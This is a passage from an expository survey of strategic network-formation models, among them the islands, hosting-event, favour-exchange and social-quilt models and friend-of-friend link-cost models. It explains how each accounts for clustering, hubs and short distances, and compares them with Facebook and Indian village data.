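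The general version allows some communities to have higher internal costs, so that their members are within two steps of each other but not all directly linked. Over a broad range of costs, every equilibrium has a diameter of at most 5, and on average, more than two thirds of a person's links are inside their own community. Clustering in large populations is at least $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of communities with high internal costs. The triangles still come from links that cost less than $\delta - \delta^2$. Gallo also shows that unequal knowledge can't replace unequal costs, because if all links cost the same, there are equilibria in which people link to everyone in the other community and to nobody in their own.

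Some equilibria have a hub when outside links cost more. In the example, if $C$ is between 2.5 and 2.75, one cognizant person can be linked to all the other cognizant people, who are not linked to one another. With 200 communities of ten, that person has 208 contacts, the other cognizant people have 10 each, and everybody else has 9. Gallo accepts that degrees vary too little for their distribution to be informative.

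The model offers a reason why a few people hold the links between groups. But it assumes these people already know the wider network, and in practice they may know it because they already have friends across it. The ignorance it assumes in others is also extreme, although Gallo reports that the results hold when ignorant people know how many links a sample of outsiders have. The separation between communities also persists when up to half of each community is cognizant.

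### Similarity along several dimensions

The islands model puts each person in exactly one group, but most people have colleagues, neighbours and fellow hobbyists who don't know each other. *Social distance and network structures* (Iijima and Kamada, 2017) gives everyone a position on each of $m$ dimensions, such as occupation, location and taste in music. The social distance between two people is the $k$-th smallest of their $m$ differences, so two people are close if they are close on at least $k$ dimensions. The benefit of a link falls with social distance, and every link has the same cost. There is exactly one pairwise stable network, in which people link if their social distance is below a cutoff.

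For a very large population spread evenly over the dimensions and a very small cutoff, Iijima and Kamada prove that

$$\text{clustering} = \frac{(3/4)^k}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{mean distance} = \left\lceil \frac{m}{m-k} \right\rceil \ \text{ if } k < m,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If $k = m$, the mean distance grows without limit.

| Dimensions $m$ | Close on at least $k$ | Clustering | Mean distance |
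|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.38 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.56 | No limit |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.19 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.42 | No limit |

The first row is easy to check. Suppose the two dimensions are occupation and location, and being close on either is enough for a link. Two of a person's contacts are both colleagues or both neighbours with probability 1/2. Two points that lie within the cutoff of a third on a line are within the cutoff of each other with probability 3/4. Clustering is therefore 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Distances are short because I can reach almost anyone through somebody who has my occupation and lives near them. If friends had to be close on both dimensions, each link would span only a short distance on either, and paths would be longer.

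This model produces triangles and short distances without islands, and its links are homophilous on several traits at once. It involves very little strategy, because friends of friends bring no benefit and so nobody's choice depends on anyone else's links. A triangle closes only because three people are alike. Letting the cutoff differ from person to person can produce almost any distribution of relative degrees, but the modeller chooses the cutoffs. The formulas also require very large numbers of friends. With 10,000 people and a cutoff of 1% of each dimension's range, the first row implies about 400 contacts each.

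### Are the communities explained or assumed?

The islands model takes the number of islands, their sizes and their membership as inputs, and the communities in the stable network are simply the islands. It therefore does not explain why societies divide into communities, though it is sometimes read that way. Carayol and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring the circle, since with islands and cheaper internal links "local clustering is strongly expected". Jackson and Rogers come close to conceding the point when they suggest defining an island as a set of people who can link to each other cheaply, which makes the claim that islands become tight groups nearly circular.

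The alternative models don't explain where distinct groups come from either. Gallo's communities are also given in advance. The circle assumes no groups, but it has no built-in boundaries either, since everyone is at the centre of their own neighbourhood. Iijima and Kamada's evenly spread population also lacks built-in boundaries, and it has homophily without distinct communities.

The islands model explains when differences in link costs affect the structure of the network. If $C$ is below $\delta - \delta^2$, everyone links to everyone, so the islands can't be distinguished in the network even though links within them cost less. Above that level, the groups remain distinct, but they stay connected because the first links between two separate groups are so valuable. This holds in every equilibrium within the theorem's cost range.

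The model is much less successful at reproducing unequal degrees. In the five-island example, everyone must have between 9 and 19 contacts, a far narrower range than in the Facebook sample. Jackson and Rogers describe the networks as "much too regular to resemble" real ones. They conjecture that a version in which chance partly determines who meets whom would begin to explain the spread of degrees.

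## Networks formed by hosting events: triangles in every equilibrium

The islands model produces triangles by assuming that links within predefined groups take little effort. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Affiliation Networks* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2010) produces them in a model where people are identical and have no location. People in this model don't choose links directly. They choose which events to host and whom to invite, and two people become linked once they see each other often enough, no matter who invited them. The hitchhikers in the title are guests who make friends this way while someone else bears the burden of hosting.

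Each event has a guest list and a rate, such as twice a month. Every time it takes place, the host pays a fixed cost $b$ plus $c$ for each guest. Guests pay nothing and always come. Two people are linked if the events they both attend add up to a rate of at least 1, where 1 stands for however often people must meet to stay friends. Person $v$'s utility is

$$u_v = a\,d_v - \sum_i r_{v,i}\,(c\,g_{v,i} + b),$$

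where $d_v$ is the number of $v$'s links, each worth $a$, and $r_{v,i}$ and $g_{v,i}$ are the rate and the number of guests of the $i$-th event that $v$ hosts. Friends of friends bring no benefit, unlike in the connections model, and neither do friends who know each other. So nobody in this model is paid for triangles. Invitations need no consent, so the test of stability is Nash equilibrium.

The results depend on $\gamma = a/c$, the ratio of a link's value to the cost of creating it alone by inviting the other person at rate 1. If $\gamma$ is above 1 and $b$ is less than $a - c$, any unlinked person is worth inviting, so the complete network is the only equilibrium. The interesting case is $\gamma < 1$, where nobody will maintain a link alone. Borgs and colleagues assume that $b$ is positive but tiny.

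### Sharing the hosting

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each host the other two at rate 1/3. Any two of them meet at a total rate of 1 across all three people's events, so all three are linked. If Ann stopped inviting Bob, she would save $c/3$, but they would meet at a rate of only 2/3 and she would lose a link worth $a$. She keeps inviting him if $a > c/3$, which means $\gamma > 1/3$. Inviting him more often would cost more and gain her nothing.

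When $\gamma$ is 1/3 or less, no arrangement of events can support the triangle. A host always invites each person at a rate below $\gamma$, because at $\gamma$ the invitations would cost as much as the link is worth. Three hosts would therefore each contribute less than 1/3, and their total would fall short of 1.

The three need not share the hosting equally. Suppose $\gamma = 0.6$, $c = 1$ and $b$ is negligible. In one equilibrium, Ann and Bob each host at rate 1/2 and Carol never hosts, so Ann and Bob each get 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 and Carol gets 1.2. In another, all three host and each gets about 0.53.

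In larger groups, each person spends less per friend. If everyone in a group of $\ell$ people hosts all the others at rate $1/\ell$, each person spends $c/\ell$ per friend, and the group is sustainable when $\gamma > 1/\ell$. A group of ten therefore needs $\gamma$ above 0.1. Two friends with no common friends need $\gamma$ above 0.5, and they spend the most to maintain their friendship, at $c/2$ each.

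### Why a chain of friends closes

Borgs and colleagues prove that when $\gamma < 1$, each person has at most one link without a common contact. Take a chain in which Ann is friends with Bob and Carol, and nobody has any other friends. Ann must invite both of them, since neither will do all the hosting. Inviting them together rather than separately saves a fixed cost. Suppose she invites them together at rate 1/2, and each of them invites her back at rate 1/2.

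Bob and Carol now meet at Ann's events at rate 1/2. Carol can become friends with Bob by also inviting him at rate 1/2, the same rate at which she invites Ann, and she can add him to an event she is already hosting. If Ann is worth inviting, so is Bob, so the chain is not an equilibrium. Once Carol has added Bob, he can stop hosting, which leaves the triangle with two hosts.

The general proof has the same structure. Suppose Ann has two links without a common contact.

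1. To save fixed costs, Ann has her most frequent guest at every event she hosts. Call him Bob. At least one of the two links is with somebody else, Carol.
2. Hosts invite only people with whom they end up linked, so anyone who invited both Ann and Carol would be a common contact. Ann and Carol therefore meet only at each other's events. If Ann invites Carol at rate $r$, Carol must invite Ann at rate $1-r$.
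3. Bob is present whenever Carol is at Ann's, so Carol already meets him at rate $r$ or more. She can link to him by inviting him at a rate of at most $1-r$, no more than she spends on Ann.
4. Carol and Bob are therefore linked, which makes Bob a common contact of Ann and Carol and contradicts the starting assumption.

A common friend makes a direct link easier to form in this model, because the two people already meet at the friend's events, whereas in the connections model a common friend makes the link less valuable. A second common friend makes the link easier still. Four people with only one link missing between them therefore form an equilibrium only if $\gamma > 1/2$, while a single triangle needs only 1/3. At lower values of $\gamma$, the unlinked pair would meet so often at their shared friends' events that one of them would gain by hosting the extra events needed to form the link.

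The argument requires a positive fixed cost $b$, however small. If $b$ were zero, Ann could host Bob and Carol on separate evenings at no extra cost, and Bob and Carol would never meet. The chain would then be an equilibrium for any $\gamma$ between 1/2 and 1, and so would a star of any size. The argument also assumes that a crowded party contributes as much to a friendship as a dinner for two. Borgs and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption but do not work out the consequences.

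Fershtman and Persitz, in *Social Clubs and Social Networks*, analyse a related model in which people pay a fee for each club they join. Members of a club are linked, but the links are weaker in larger clubs. People also benefit from indirect contacts. Fershtman and Persitz offer clubs as a third explanation of high clustering, besides homophily and a preference for friends of friends. But when every club must have exactly two members, their model becomes the connections model, in which the star, a network with no triangles, can be stable. Triangles therefore depend on group meetings being a reasonably good way to make friends.

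*Triadic closure in two-mode networks* (2010) warns that when researchers infer links from joint attendance, shared events can create triangles automatically, since a single action can tie a person to several others and tie those others to one another. The hosting model avoids the crudest version of this problem because attending one event together is not enough for a link, so guests who meet only at Ann's may never become friends.

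### How much clustering the argument guarantees

Consider someone with $d_i \ge 2$ contacts. At least $d_i - 1$ of them share another contact with that person, so each of these belongs to at least one of the person's triangles. A triangle uses two contacts, so there are at least $(d_i-1)/2$ triangles, out of $d_i(d_i-1)/2$ pairs of contacts. This gives

$$C_i \;\ge\; \frac{(d_i-1)/2}{d_i(d_i-1)/2} \;=\; \frac{1}{d_i}.$$

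The average of $1/d_i$ is at least $1/\bar d$, where $\bar d$ is the average degree. So if everyone has at least two contacts, average clustering is at least $1/\bar d$.

People with a single contact weaken the guarantee. In a connected network of three or more people, each of them is attached to someone with at least two contacts. Nobody can have two such friends, because a link to a person with no other contacts has no common contact. So at least half the population has two or more contacts, and the average degree within that half is at most $2\bar d$. Averaging clustering over these people, as Borgs and colleagues do, gives

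$$C_{\text{average}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\bar d}$$

in every connected equilibrium. Counting people with one contact as zero could halve the bound again. Disconnected equilibria need not have any triangles. When $\gamma < 1$, a population in which nobody hosts anything is in equilibrium, and when $\gamma$ is between 1/2 and 1, so is one in which everybody has exactly one friend.

At the Facebook sample's average degree of 43.7, the guaranteed clustering is about 0.011, close to the chance level and far below the observed 0.606. The same reasoning guarantees about 28,700 triangles in a network with as many people and links as the sample, but the sample has 1,612,010, according to SNAP.

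The guarantee is more informative for very large networks, because it depends on how many friends people have, not on population size. *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* reports an average of about 190 friends across all 721 million users. With that average, the model guarantees clustering of 0.0026, roughly ten thousand times the chance level. Measured clustering is still much higher, averaging 0.14 among users with 100 friends, for whom the model guarantees only 0.01.

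The bound cannot be raised much, because some equilibria come close to it. Suppose everyone belongs to 22 groups of three, in a population so large that the groups barely overlap, and invites all 44 contacts to one event at rate 1/3. Members of the same group meet at three people's events, so they are linked. Two of Ann's contacts from different groups meet only at Ann's event. To form a link, one would have to invite the other at rate 2/3, which is not worthwhile if $\gamma$ is below 2/3. Clustering is therefore 1/43, or about 0.02. On Facebook, by contrast, users with 500 friends typically have a core of at least 54 friends, each of whom knows at least 53 of the others.

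A lower $\gamma$ forces people into larger groups and raises the guaranteed level of clustering. Only two linked people and their common contacts can host events that the two both attend, and each host contributes less than $\gamma$, so a pair with $m$ common contacts needs $(m+2)\gamma > 1$. At $\gamma = 0.1$, every linked pair has at least nine common contacts, and at the sample's average degree clustering is at least 0.21. Guaranteeing the observed 0.6 would require a $\gamma$ of about 1/27. But then everyone would have at least 27 contacts, and at least half the sample has fewer. This argument therefore can't guarantee the observed clustering at any $\gamma$ that allows contact counts as low as theirs.

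*A Clustering Coefficient Network Formation Game*, by Brautbar and Kearns, models people who do want triangles. Each player's payoff is their own clustering minus a price $\alpha$ for every link they buy. For $\alpha$ below 1/2, and leaving aside some degenerate equilibria, average clustering stays above a level that depends only on $\alpha$. But the model gives an odd picture of friendship. Someone whose only two friends know each other has a clustering of 1 and gains nothing from a third friend. Anyone who buys links ends up with fewer than $3/\alpha$ contacts, and the most popular people have the lowest payoffs.

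### Hubs surrounded by triangles

A star with more than one follower cannot be an equilibrium here, though stars are equilibria of the connections model at some link costs. In equilibrium, a hub can have at most one link to someone with whom it shares no contact. Followers in a star are linked only to the hub, so all of the hub's links are of this kind.

A hub can still have any number of contacts if they come in pairs who know each other. In the five-person network that illustrated the two clustering formulas, A knows B, C, D and E, B knows C, and D knows E. This network is an equilibrium for any $\gamma$ between 1/3 and 1. When $\gamma$ is above 1/2, B and C can each host the other and A at rate 1/2, D and E can do the same, and A does not need to host. The two pairs never meet, so somebody would have to invite at rate 1 to form a link between them, which costs more than the link is worth.

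Adding more pairs doesn't affect the existing ones. With 100 pairs, $\gamma = 0.6$ and $c = 1$, the hub has 200 links and a utility of 120, while everyone else has a utility of about 0.2. Total clustering in this network falls towards zero as the number of pairs grows, so the model's guarantee applies only to average clustering.

This hub maintains all its friendships by attending events that others host, which would be exhausting. If friends need to meet once a month, a hub with 100 pairs of friends attends 100 events a month. The model allows this because attending has no cost. Borgs and colleagues mention such a cost as a possible extension, and any realistic one would limit the size of hubs.

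### Almost any set of degrees

Pairs and larger groups can be attached to many hubs at once, and Borgs and colleagues use this to build networks with degrees chosen in advance. Their theorem takes $\gamma$ between 1/2 and 2/3 and a list of desired degrees that meets three conditions:

- For some cutoff $K$, the people with 2 to $K$ contacts are at least as numerous as all the contacts of those above $K$ added together.
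- The number of people with exactly two contacts is at most the sum of $d_i - 3$ over everyone with six or more.
- The number of people with one contact is at most a third of the number with four or more.

Then there is a connected equilibrium whose degrees match the list, apart from a total discrepancy that depends on $K$ but not on population size.

The construction starts by attaching pairs of two-contact people to the best-connected person, as in the hub example. It fills the remaining places around the hubs with larger groups. For instance, five people who each want five contacts can form a group and also invite the hub, so that each has the other four and the hub as contacts. Everyone left over joins groups of moderate size, and single links connect these groups. $\gamma$ must exceed 1/2 because two people have to maintain each of these links alone. The upper limit of 2/3 keeps people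 who meet at rate 1/3 through a shared friend from linking. No one in the finished network invites more than $K + 3$ people, however many contacts the hubs have.

Power laws qualify if their exponent is above 2 and not too many people have only one or two contacts. A power law in which everyone has at least three contacts meets the second condition. One that starts at a single contact does not, and no other construction could produce it, because an exponent above 2 would leave more than 60% of people with just one contact. In any connected equilibrium with three or more people, at most half can have just one.

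Within these limits, the theorem shows that unequal degrees are possible but does not predict which degrees will arise. At $\gamma = 0.6$, a population of about 4,000 has many equilibria, including all of the following.

| Equilibrium network | Degrees | Average clustering | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in one group | All about 4,000 | 1 | 1 |
| One hub and 2,000 pairs | Hub 4,000, others 2 | Nearly 1 | 2 |
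| Chain of 1,000 groups of four | 3 or 4 | 0.75 | 1,999 |

In the chain, a single link joins each group to the next, and the two people it connects each maintain their side by inviting the other at rate 1/2. The chain's enormous diameter shows another gap in the model, which gives nobody a reason to build a shortcut. A link to someone in a remote group is worth the same as any other link, unlike in the islands model, and it costs more than a link to a friend's friend.

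Borgs and colleagues don't determine which equilibria would emerge over time, but suggest studying a population in which newcomers arrive and host events, and the others adjust. Without such a process, the model fits a network with large hubs no better than one in which everybody has three or four friends.

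## Favour exchange: links kept because a common friend would punish a refusal

In the hosting model, a common friend makes a friendship easier to maintain. A common friend can also make it more dependable. If Ann would lose their common friend Carol by letting Bob down, Bob has a reason to trust Ann. Sociologists such as James Coleman had long argued that closed triangles help people cooperate, and Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan worked out when this argument holds in *Social Capital and Social Quilts* (2012).

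Their model starts from a given network and asks which links survive. From time to time someone needs a favour from a contact, such as a loan or a bag of rice. The favour costs the giver $c$ and is worth a larger amount $v$ to the receiver. A contact who refuses saves $c$, but the link between the two is gone for good. In each period, each person in a linked pair needs a favour from the other with probability $p$, and people value a payoff one period later at $\beta$ times its worth today, where $\beta$ is below 1. In the simplified version by Gallo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks*, a lasting link is then worth

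$$b = \frac{p\,(v-c)}{1-\beta}$$

to each of the two. People do a favour when refusing would cost them $m$ links in total and $mb > c$.

Suppose $v = 16$, $c = 10$, $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.99$, so that $b = 6$. If Ann and Bob have no other contacts, Ann saves 10 by refusing Bob and loses only 6. Because they need each other so rarely, each would refuse the other, even though both would gain from a lifetime of favours. If $p$ were 0.02, the link would be worth 12, and they could keep exchanging favours without any other contacts.

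Now suppose Ann and Bob each also exchange favours with Carol. If Ann refuses Bob, each of them has only the link to Carol left. A single link is worth 6, so either of them would refuse Carol's next request. Carol can foresee this, so she has no reason to help them either. By refusing, Ann would therefore save 10 but lose both links, worth 12, so she does the favour. The same reasoning applies to Bob and Carol, so all three links last.

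Carol's link with Ann ends because it can't survive without the other links, even if Carol isn't angry with Ann. A village could in principle sustain many more networks by threatening to cut off anyone who refused a favour, but once someone had refused, the villagers would often do better to forgive and carry on. Jackson and colleagues therefore use renegotiation-proof equilibria. In these equilibria, people must end up in a network they can sustain after a refusal, and they must not be able to agree on a better sustainable one.

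### Keeping the damage local

Renegotiation-proofness alone does not produce triangles. With the same numbers, a circle of 100 people is also renegotiation-proof, although it has no triangles. If one person refuses a favour, that link breaks and the remaining chain unravels from its ends, so the refuser loses both links. A single mistaken refusal would therefore destroy all 100 links, most of them between people who had nothing to do with it.

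Jackson and colleagues therefore require what they call robustness against social contagion, meaning that a refusal may destroy only links among the refuser and the refuser's own contacts. When $c$ lies between $b$ and $2b$, the networks that meet this requirement are unions of triangles with no closed loop of more than three people, which they call social quilts. Two triangles in a quilt can share one person but not two, because two triangles with a common side contain a loop of four. Longer loops fail because a loop is sustainable by itself. If earlier refusals reduced the network to that loop, the next refusal would destroy the whole loop.

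The patches of a quilt are larger when links are worth less. If $b = 4$ and $c = 10$, people will do a favour only if refusing would lose them at least three links, so the patches are groups of four in which everyone exchanges favours with everyone else.

The five people in the example for the clustering formulas form a quilt of two triangles that meet at A. If B refuses C a favour, all three links among A, B and C disappear, so A loses two links without having refused anyone. A keeps the links with D and E.

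### Support and clustering

In every quilt, any two linked people have a common contact. Jackson and colleagues call such a link supported, and they show that every link in a robust equilibrium is supported, even when costs and benefits differ between people. The support of a network is the share of its links that are supported.

Every link in a network can be supported even when clustering is low. For example, nine people might live in three households of three and work in three crews, each with one member from every household. If everyone is linked only to their housemates and workmates, all 18 links are supported. But no one's housemates are linked to their workmates, so only two of the six pairs of each person's contacts are linked, and clustering is 1/3 by either formula. With 27 people and a third set of three-person groups arranged in the same way, support is still 100% and clustering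 falls to 0.2.

Full support does guarantee some clustering. Each of a person's $d_i$ contacts must know at least one of the others, which requires at least $d_i/2$ triangles, so the person's clustering is at least $1/(d_i-1)$. If everyone has a link, average clustering is at least $1/(\bar d-1)$. At the Facebook sample's average degree of 43.7, this minimum is 0.023, about twice the hosting model's guarantee but far below the observed 0.606.

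### Favours in 75 Indian villages

Jackson and colleagues measured support in data from 75 villages in Karnataka, in southern India. Jackson and three other economists had collected the data for a study of microfinance. Villagers named the people they socialised with and the people with whom they exchanged money, kerosene or rice, advice and medical help. The favour networks had high support and low clustering, as the theory allows.

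High support combined with low clustering is weak evidence for the theory. For any person, the supported share of links is at least as high as their clustering, whatever the reason for the links. Even if links formed at random, in a village of 395 people with six partners each, about 9% of links would be supported, while clustering would be about 1.5%.

Groups can widen the gap between support and clustering even when nobody punishes anyone. If people choose their six partners at random, but only from the 40 people in their own neighbourhood, about 60% of links are supported while clustering is only 0.15. Caste and kinship can have the same effect, so a convincing test has to compare the villages with a benchmark that includes such groups.

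The 2010 version of the study used exponential random graph models to make its comparison with chance. These models assign each possible network a probability based on how many links, triangles and other patterns it contains. Chandrasekhar and Jackson (2016), in *A Network Formation Model Based on Subgraphs*, warned that estimates from the useful versions of these models "cannot be trusted in general". They proposed treating a network as a set of links and triangles that form separately and overlap.

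A more telling comparison is between favour links and information links in the same villages. Favours need enforcement, while passing on information takes little effort. Favour links are supported more often than information links (p = 0.0146). Caste and neighbourhood shape both kinds of link, so they can't explain the difference unless they matter more for favours. They may well, since people probably restrict borrowing to relatives more than they restrict conversation.

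*The Local Approach to Causal Inference under Network Interference* (2021) finds a result in the same villages that fits the theory less well. It first compares people who have a single friend, where that friend is also friends with either one or two other villagers. The second villager gives the person another relationship that the friend could support, without changing the person's clustering, but the person does no more favours (the estimated difference is between −0.05 and 0.06). When the person is also friends with one of the two villagers, support and clustering are both higher, and the person does 0.3 to 0.55 more favours. The study suggests that clustering may matter after all. However, the person in this second comparison also has an extra friend, and people may do more favours simply because they have more friends.

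### The direction of support

Favours can go in one direction, but the original model assumes that the two sides help each other equally. *Two-Step Estimation of a Strategic Network Formation Model with Clustering* (Ridder and Sheng, 2020) takes direction into account. Its 2025 version estimates a model in which villagers choose whom to help, using data from one of the 75 villages, with 395 people and 155,630 possible one-way links. In the model, villagers know each other's gender, age, education and caste, but not each other's private reasons for helping.

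Consider Ann's decision whether to help Bob. Ridder and Sheng distinguish two ways in which Carol could matter:

- **Inward support:** Carol helps both Ann and Bob.
- **Outward support:** Ann helps Carol, and Carol and Bob have a favour link in either direction.

Outward support has a large effect. One more such link through a third person adds about 2.3 units to Ann's utility from helping Bob, compared with 1.2 for belonging to the same caste. The estimate for inward support is about 0.9, with a standard error of 0.5. This is too imprecise to justify Ridder and Sheng's conclusion that receiving a favour from Carol has no impact on Ann's decision. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 2, where the interval for outward support begins.

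If the difference is real, it is hard to reconcile with the punishment explanation. Someone who refuses a favour should fear losing the help they receive, so inward support should matter most. Ann would lose little by losing the chance to help Carol, unless she expected Carol to repay her. The result can be explained at least as well by people helping everyone in a particular circle, such as an extended family.

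The estimates do count against the simplest rival explanation, that people link to others of the same caste and gender and so end up with common contacts. Ridder and Sheng include these similarities in their model and still find a strong effect of outward support. The model predicts far too little support when it leaves out all effects of other links, and comes close to the observed distribution when it includes them all. Including these effects also lowers the estimated effect of sharing a caste from 1.7 to 1.2, so a model without them would exaggerate homophily.

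They do not control for kinship or place of residence, though, and they leave unobserved differences between individuals to later work. Two cousins who live next door to a third will have a common contact whether or not anyone enforces favours. Estimated link-choice models generally have difficulty separating a taste for common friends from such unobserved similarity.

The assumption that favours are mutual is doubtful. *A cross-cultural dataset on the structure of social networks* (2026), from the ENDOW project, reports how often people named each other as sources of information and emotional support. In the median community, reciprocity was 0.32 in the women's networks and 0.22 in the men's, against about 0.6 in typical friendship networks. Some people may have forgotten to name a helper, but a villager who only gives help would lose no favours by stopping.

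### Do people see the punishment coming?

Ann does Bob a favour only if she can work out that refusing would also end her link with Carol. Gallo and colleagues tested this with 225 students at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The computer placed each student in a small network and selected students in turn to delete one of their links or keep them all. Students earned 110 points for each link they deleted and 100 for each of their links that survived to the end, so a link was worth keeping only if deleting it would lead to the loss of another.

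Students deleted fewer links in equilibrium networks than in others, as the theory predicts. Quilts did no better than the other equilibrium networks. The networks that lasted best were single loops of three, four or five people, where the odds of a deletion were about a third of those in equilibrium networks with several loops. In a single loop, it is easy to see that one deletion leads to the loss of every link, whereas someone in two joined triangles has to work out which links would survive.

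Equilibrium networks with several loops, including quilts of two or three triangles, did not do significantly better than non-equilibrium ones. This is a problem for the theory, since a village-sized quilt contains many triangles. In the first rounds, students' generosity predicted their choices better than the network did. The network became important only after they had practised against computer players that made no mistakes. Villagers have years of practice, but their networks are much larger and they don't see a diagram of them.

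### Quilts with and without hubs

The model explains why people keep triangles better than it explains how they form them. Every robust equilibrium that has any links contains triangles, but the model doesn't show that people would reach such an equilibrium. The empty network is also an equilibrium. People in the model can lose links but can't add new ones, and a link between two strangers isn't worth maintaining until a third person joins them.

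The favour-exchange model makes no prediction about homophily, because the people in it are identical and any three of them can form a triangle. Villagers may find it easier to enforce favours within a caste, but that would be an additional assumption.

Hubs and short distances depend on how the patches fit together. One quilt of 4,001 people joins 2,000 triangles in a chain, so nobody has more than four contacts and the diameter is 2,000. Another joins 2,000 triangles at a single person, who has 4,000 contacts, and the diameter is 2. Both are fully supported, and the model gives no reason to expect one over the other. The model does rule out the star, because the person at the centre of a large star has no supported links (Jackson, 2017, *A Typology of Social Capital and Associated Network Measures*).

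The favour-exchange model also rules out the single long links that keep distances short in the islands model. Two villagers who have no common contact and live in distant groups can't rely on each other for favours, however valuable the favours would be. A connection between the groups has to include at least a triangle, made up of either two people from one group and one from the other, or one person from each group and an outsider they both know.

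## Friends of friends as easier partners: triangles together with unequal degrees

The hosting and favour-exchange models explain triangles but not hubs. Another group of models starts from the observation that friends of friends are easier to befriend than strangers. Such friendships may take less effort to keep up, or people may meet their friends' friends more often. Both versions can produce both triangles and unequal degrees, though it is not obvious how much of this comes from people's choices.

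### When a common friend makes a link cheaper

Bilò and colleagues start from the network creation games, in which people want to be close to everyone else, and replace the uniform link cost with one that depends on the rest of the network. Each person $u$ tries to minimise

$$\text{cost}_u(G) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v:\;uv \in G} \sigma\big(d_{G-uv}(u,v)\big) \;+\; \sum_{v} d_G(u,v).$$

Here $d_G(u,v)$ is the distance between $u$ and $v$, and $d_{G-uv}(u,v)$ is the distance without their link. The function $\sigma$ gives the cost of the link as a function of the second distance, and the two friends split this cost equally. It starts at zero and is increasing and convex, so doubling the distance at least doubles the cost. If the two would be disconnected without their link, the link is a bridge and its cost is $\sigma(n)$, where $n$ is the size of the population. Forming a link requires both people's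 consent, and the equilibrium concept is pairwise stability.

Suppose $\sigma(x) = 20x^2$ and there are 1,000 people. A link between two people with a common friend costs 80, a link that closes a loop of five costs 320, and a bridge costs 20 million. The cost of a link can also change after it forms. It falls when the two friends gain a common friend, which explains why triangles close.

Suppose Ann has links to Bob and Carol that each cost at least $2\sigma(2)$. Bob pays half the cost of his link to Ann, which is at least $\sigma(2)$. If Bob and Carol link, all three links form a triangle and cost $\sigma(2)$ each. Bob now pays half the cost of two links, or $\sigma(2)$ in total. This is no more than he paid before, and he is one step closer to Carol. Carol gains in the same way, so the original network was not stable.

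Therefore, nobody in a stable network has two links that each cost $2\sigma(2)$ or more. Because $\sigma$ is convex, a link costs at least this much whenever the two friends would otherwise be four or more steps apart. If $\sigma(3) \ge 2\sigma(2)$, this also holds at three steps, so each person has at most one link without a common contact.

A similar argument limits the number of bridges to three. Bilò and colleagues show that if a network has four or more, two of them always have outer ends at most $n/2$ steps apart. Linking those ends puts both bridges on a closed loop. The person at each end used to pay $\sigma(n)/2$ for a bridge and now pays half the cost of two links, neither of which costs more than $\sigma(n/2)$. By convexity the new total is no higher than the old one, and distances are shorter, so both would agree to the link. Every link in a tree is a bridge, so no tree of five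 or more people is stable. This rules out the star and reverses the result for uniform costs, where expensive links make every equilibrium a tree.

These results guarantee some clustering. When $\sigma(3) \ge 2\sigma(2)$, each person has at most one link without a common contact, as in the hosting model, so anyone with $d_i \ge 2$ contacts has clustering of at least $1/d_i$. A person's only link is always a bridge, so at most three people can have a single contact. Average clustering in a large stable network is therefore at least about $1/\bar d$. This bound holds only for connected networks, which are the ones Bilò and colleagues study. The empty network is also stable, because a single link would still leave both people cut off from everyone else.

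The diameter is at most $\sigma(2) + 2$. Two people who are two steps apart in the middle of the longest shortest path could link at a cost of $\sigma(2)/2$ each. The link would bring each of them one step closer to about half the people on the path, so both would want it if the path were much longer than $\sigma(2)$.

### The simulated networks

The theorems say little about degrees. Whenever $\sigma(2)$ is at least 2, one stable network is the hub surrounded by pairs of followers that also appeared in the hosting model. Others consist of triangles strung along several arms, in which only the person at the centre can have more than four contacts. To see which networks people might reach, Bilò and colleagues ran simulations with

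$$\sigma(x) = 2\log_2(n)\,x^{\alpha},$$

where a higher $\alpha$ makes links between distant people relatively more expensive. Each run started from a circle or a random tree. The computer repeatedly picked an agent at random, who then made the best available change, either dropping one link or adding one if the other side agreed. A run ended when nobody could improve.

With 1,000 agents and 20 runs per setting, average clustering was high and tended to rise with $\alpha$. Bilò and colleagues fitted power laws to the degrees in networks of 3,000 agents and found exponents between 2 and 3. They also compared two of the larger networks with samples from three online social networks. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

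| | Simulated, $\alpha = 2$ | Simulated, $\alpha = 3$ | Facebook sample | Advogato | Hamsterster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,039 | 2,280 | 1,348 |
| Average degree | 12.0 | 4.0 | 43.7 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| Average clustering | 0.415 | 0.67 | 0.617 | 0.287 | 0.54 |
| Mean distance | 3.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Diameter | 8 | 11 | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Maximum degree | 72 | 55 | 1,045 | 148 | 273 |
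| Maximum ÷ average degree | 6 | 14 | 24 | 32 | 28 |

Distances and clustering are in the right range. Clustering is well above the guaranteed minimum, which is about 0.08 for the first simulated network and 0.25 for the second.

The simulated hubs are too small. The comparison with Facebook exaggerates the gap, because SNAP's sampling method favours the five best-connected people. Without them, the best-connected remaining person has 6.7 times the average number of links, which is close to the ratio for $\alpha = 2$. But the largest hubs on Advogato and Hamsterster have about 30 times the average, far more than in either simulated network.

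The cost function helps to explain why. With 3,000 agents and $\alpha = 2$, a link to a friend's friend costs each side about 46. A popular person will accept it only if it shortens their distances to others by at least 46 steps in total, or lowers the cost of their other links. A link to someone with few contacts rarely brings that much benefit. In the hosting model a hub can accept any number of invitations at no cost, whereas here it bears half the cost of every link.

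The small size of the hubs is another reason to doubt the power law. In a pure power law with an exponent of 3 and an average degree of 12, roughly 20 people out of 3,000 would have more than 72 links, and a lower exponent would usually mean even larger hubs. Nobody in the simulated network had more than 72. Bilò and colleagues judge the fit by comparing plots with a perfect power law, and they don't test alternatives such as the log-normal.

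The outcome depends on the starting network. Bilò and colleagues report that any sparse network with long distances leads to similar results, but that a star leads to "drastically different" ones. Each follower in a star bears the cost of a bridge, so any two followers can cut their costs enormously by linking to each other. Once every follower has a partner, nobody wants another link, and the process stops with one hub linked to everyone and average clustering close to 1. The same costs can therefore produce a largest hub with 72 contacts or one with 2,999.

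The process need not stop at all. Bilò and colleagues give an example with five agents, which works when $\sigma(x) = 1.5x$, in which four moves lead back to the starting network:

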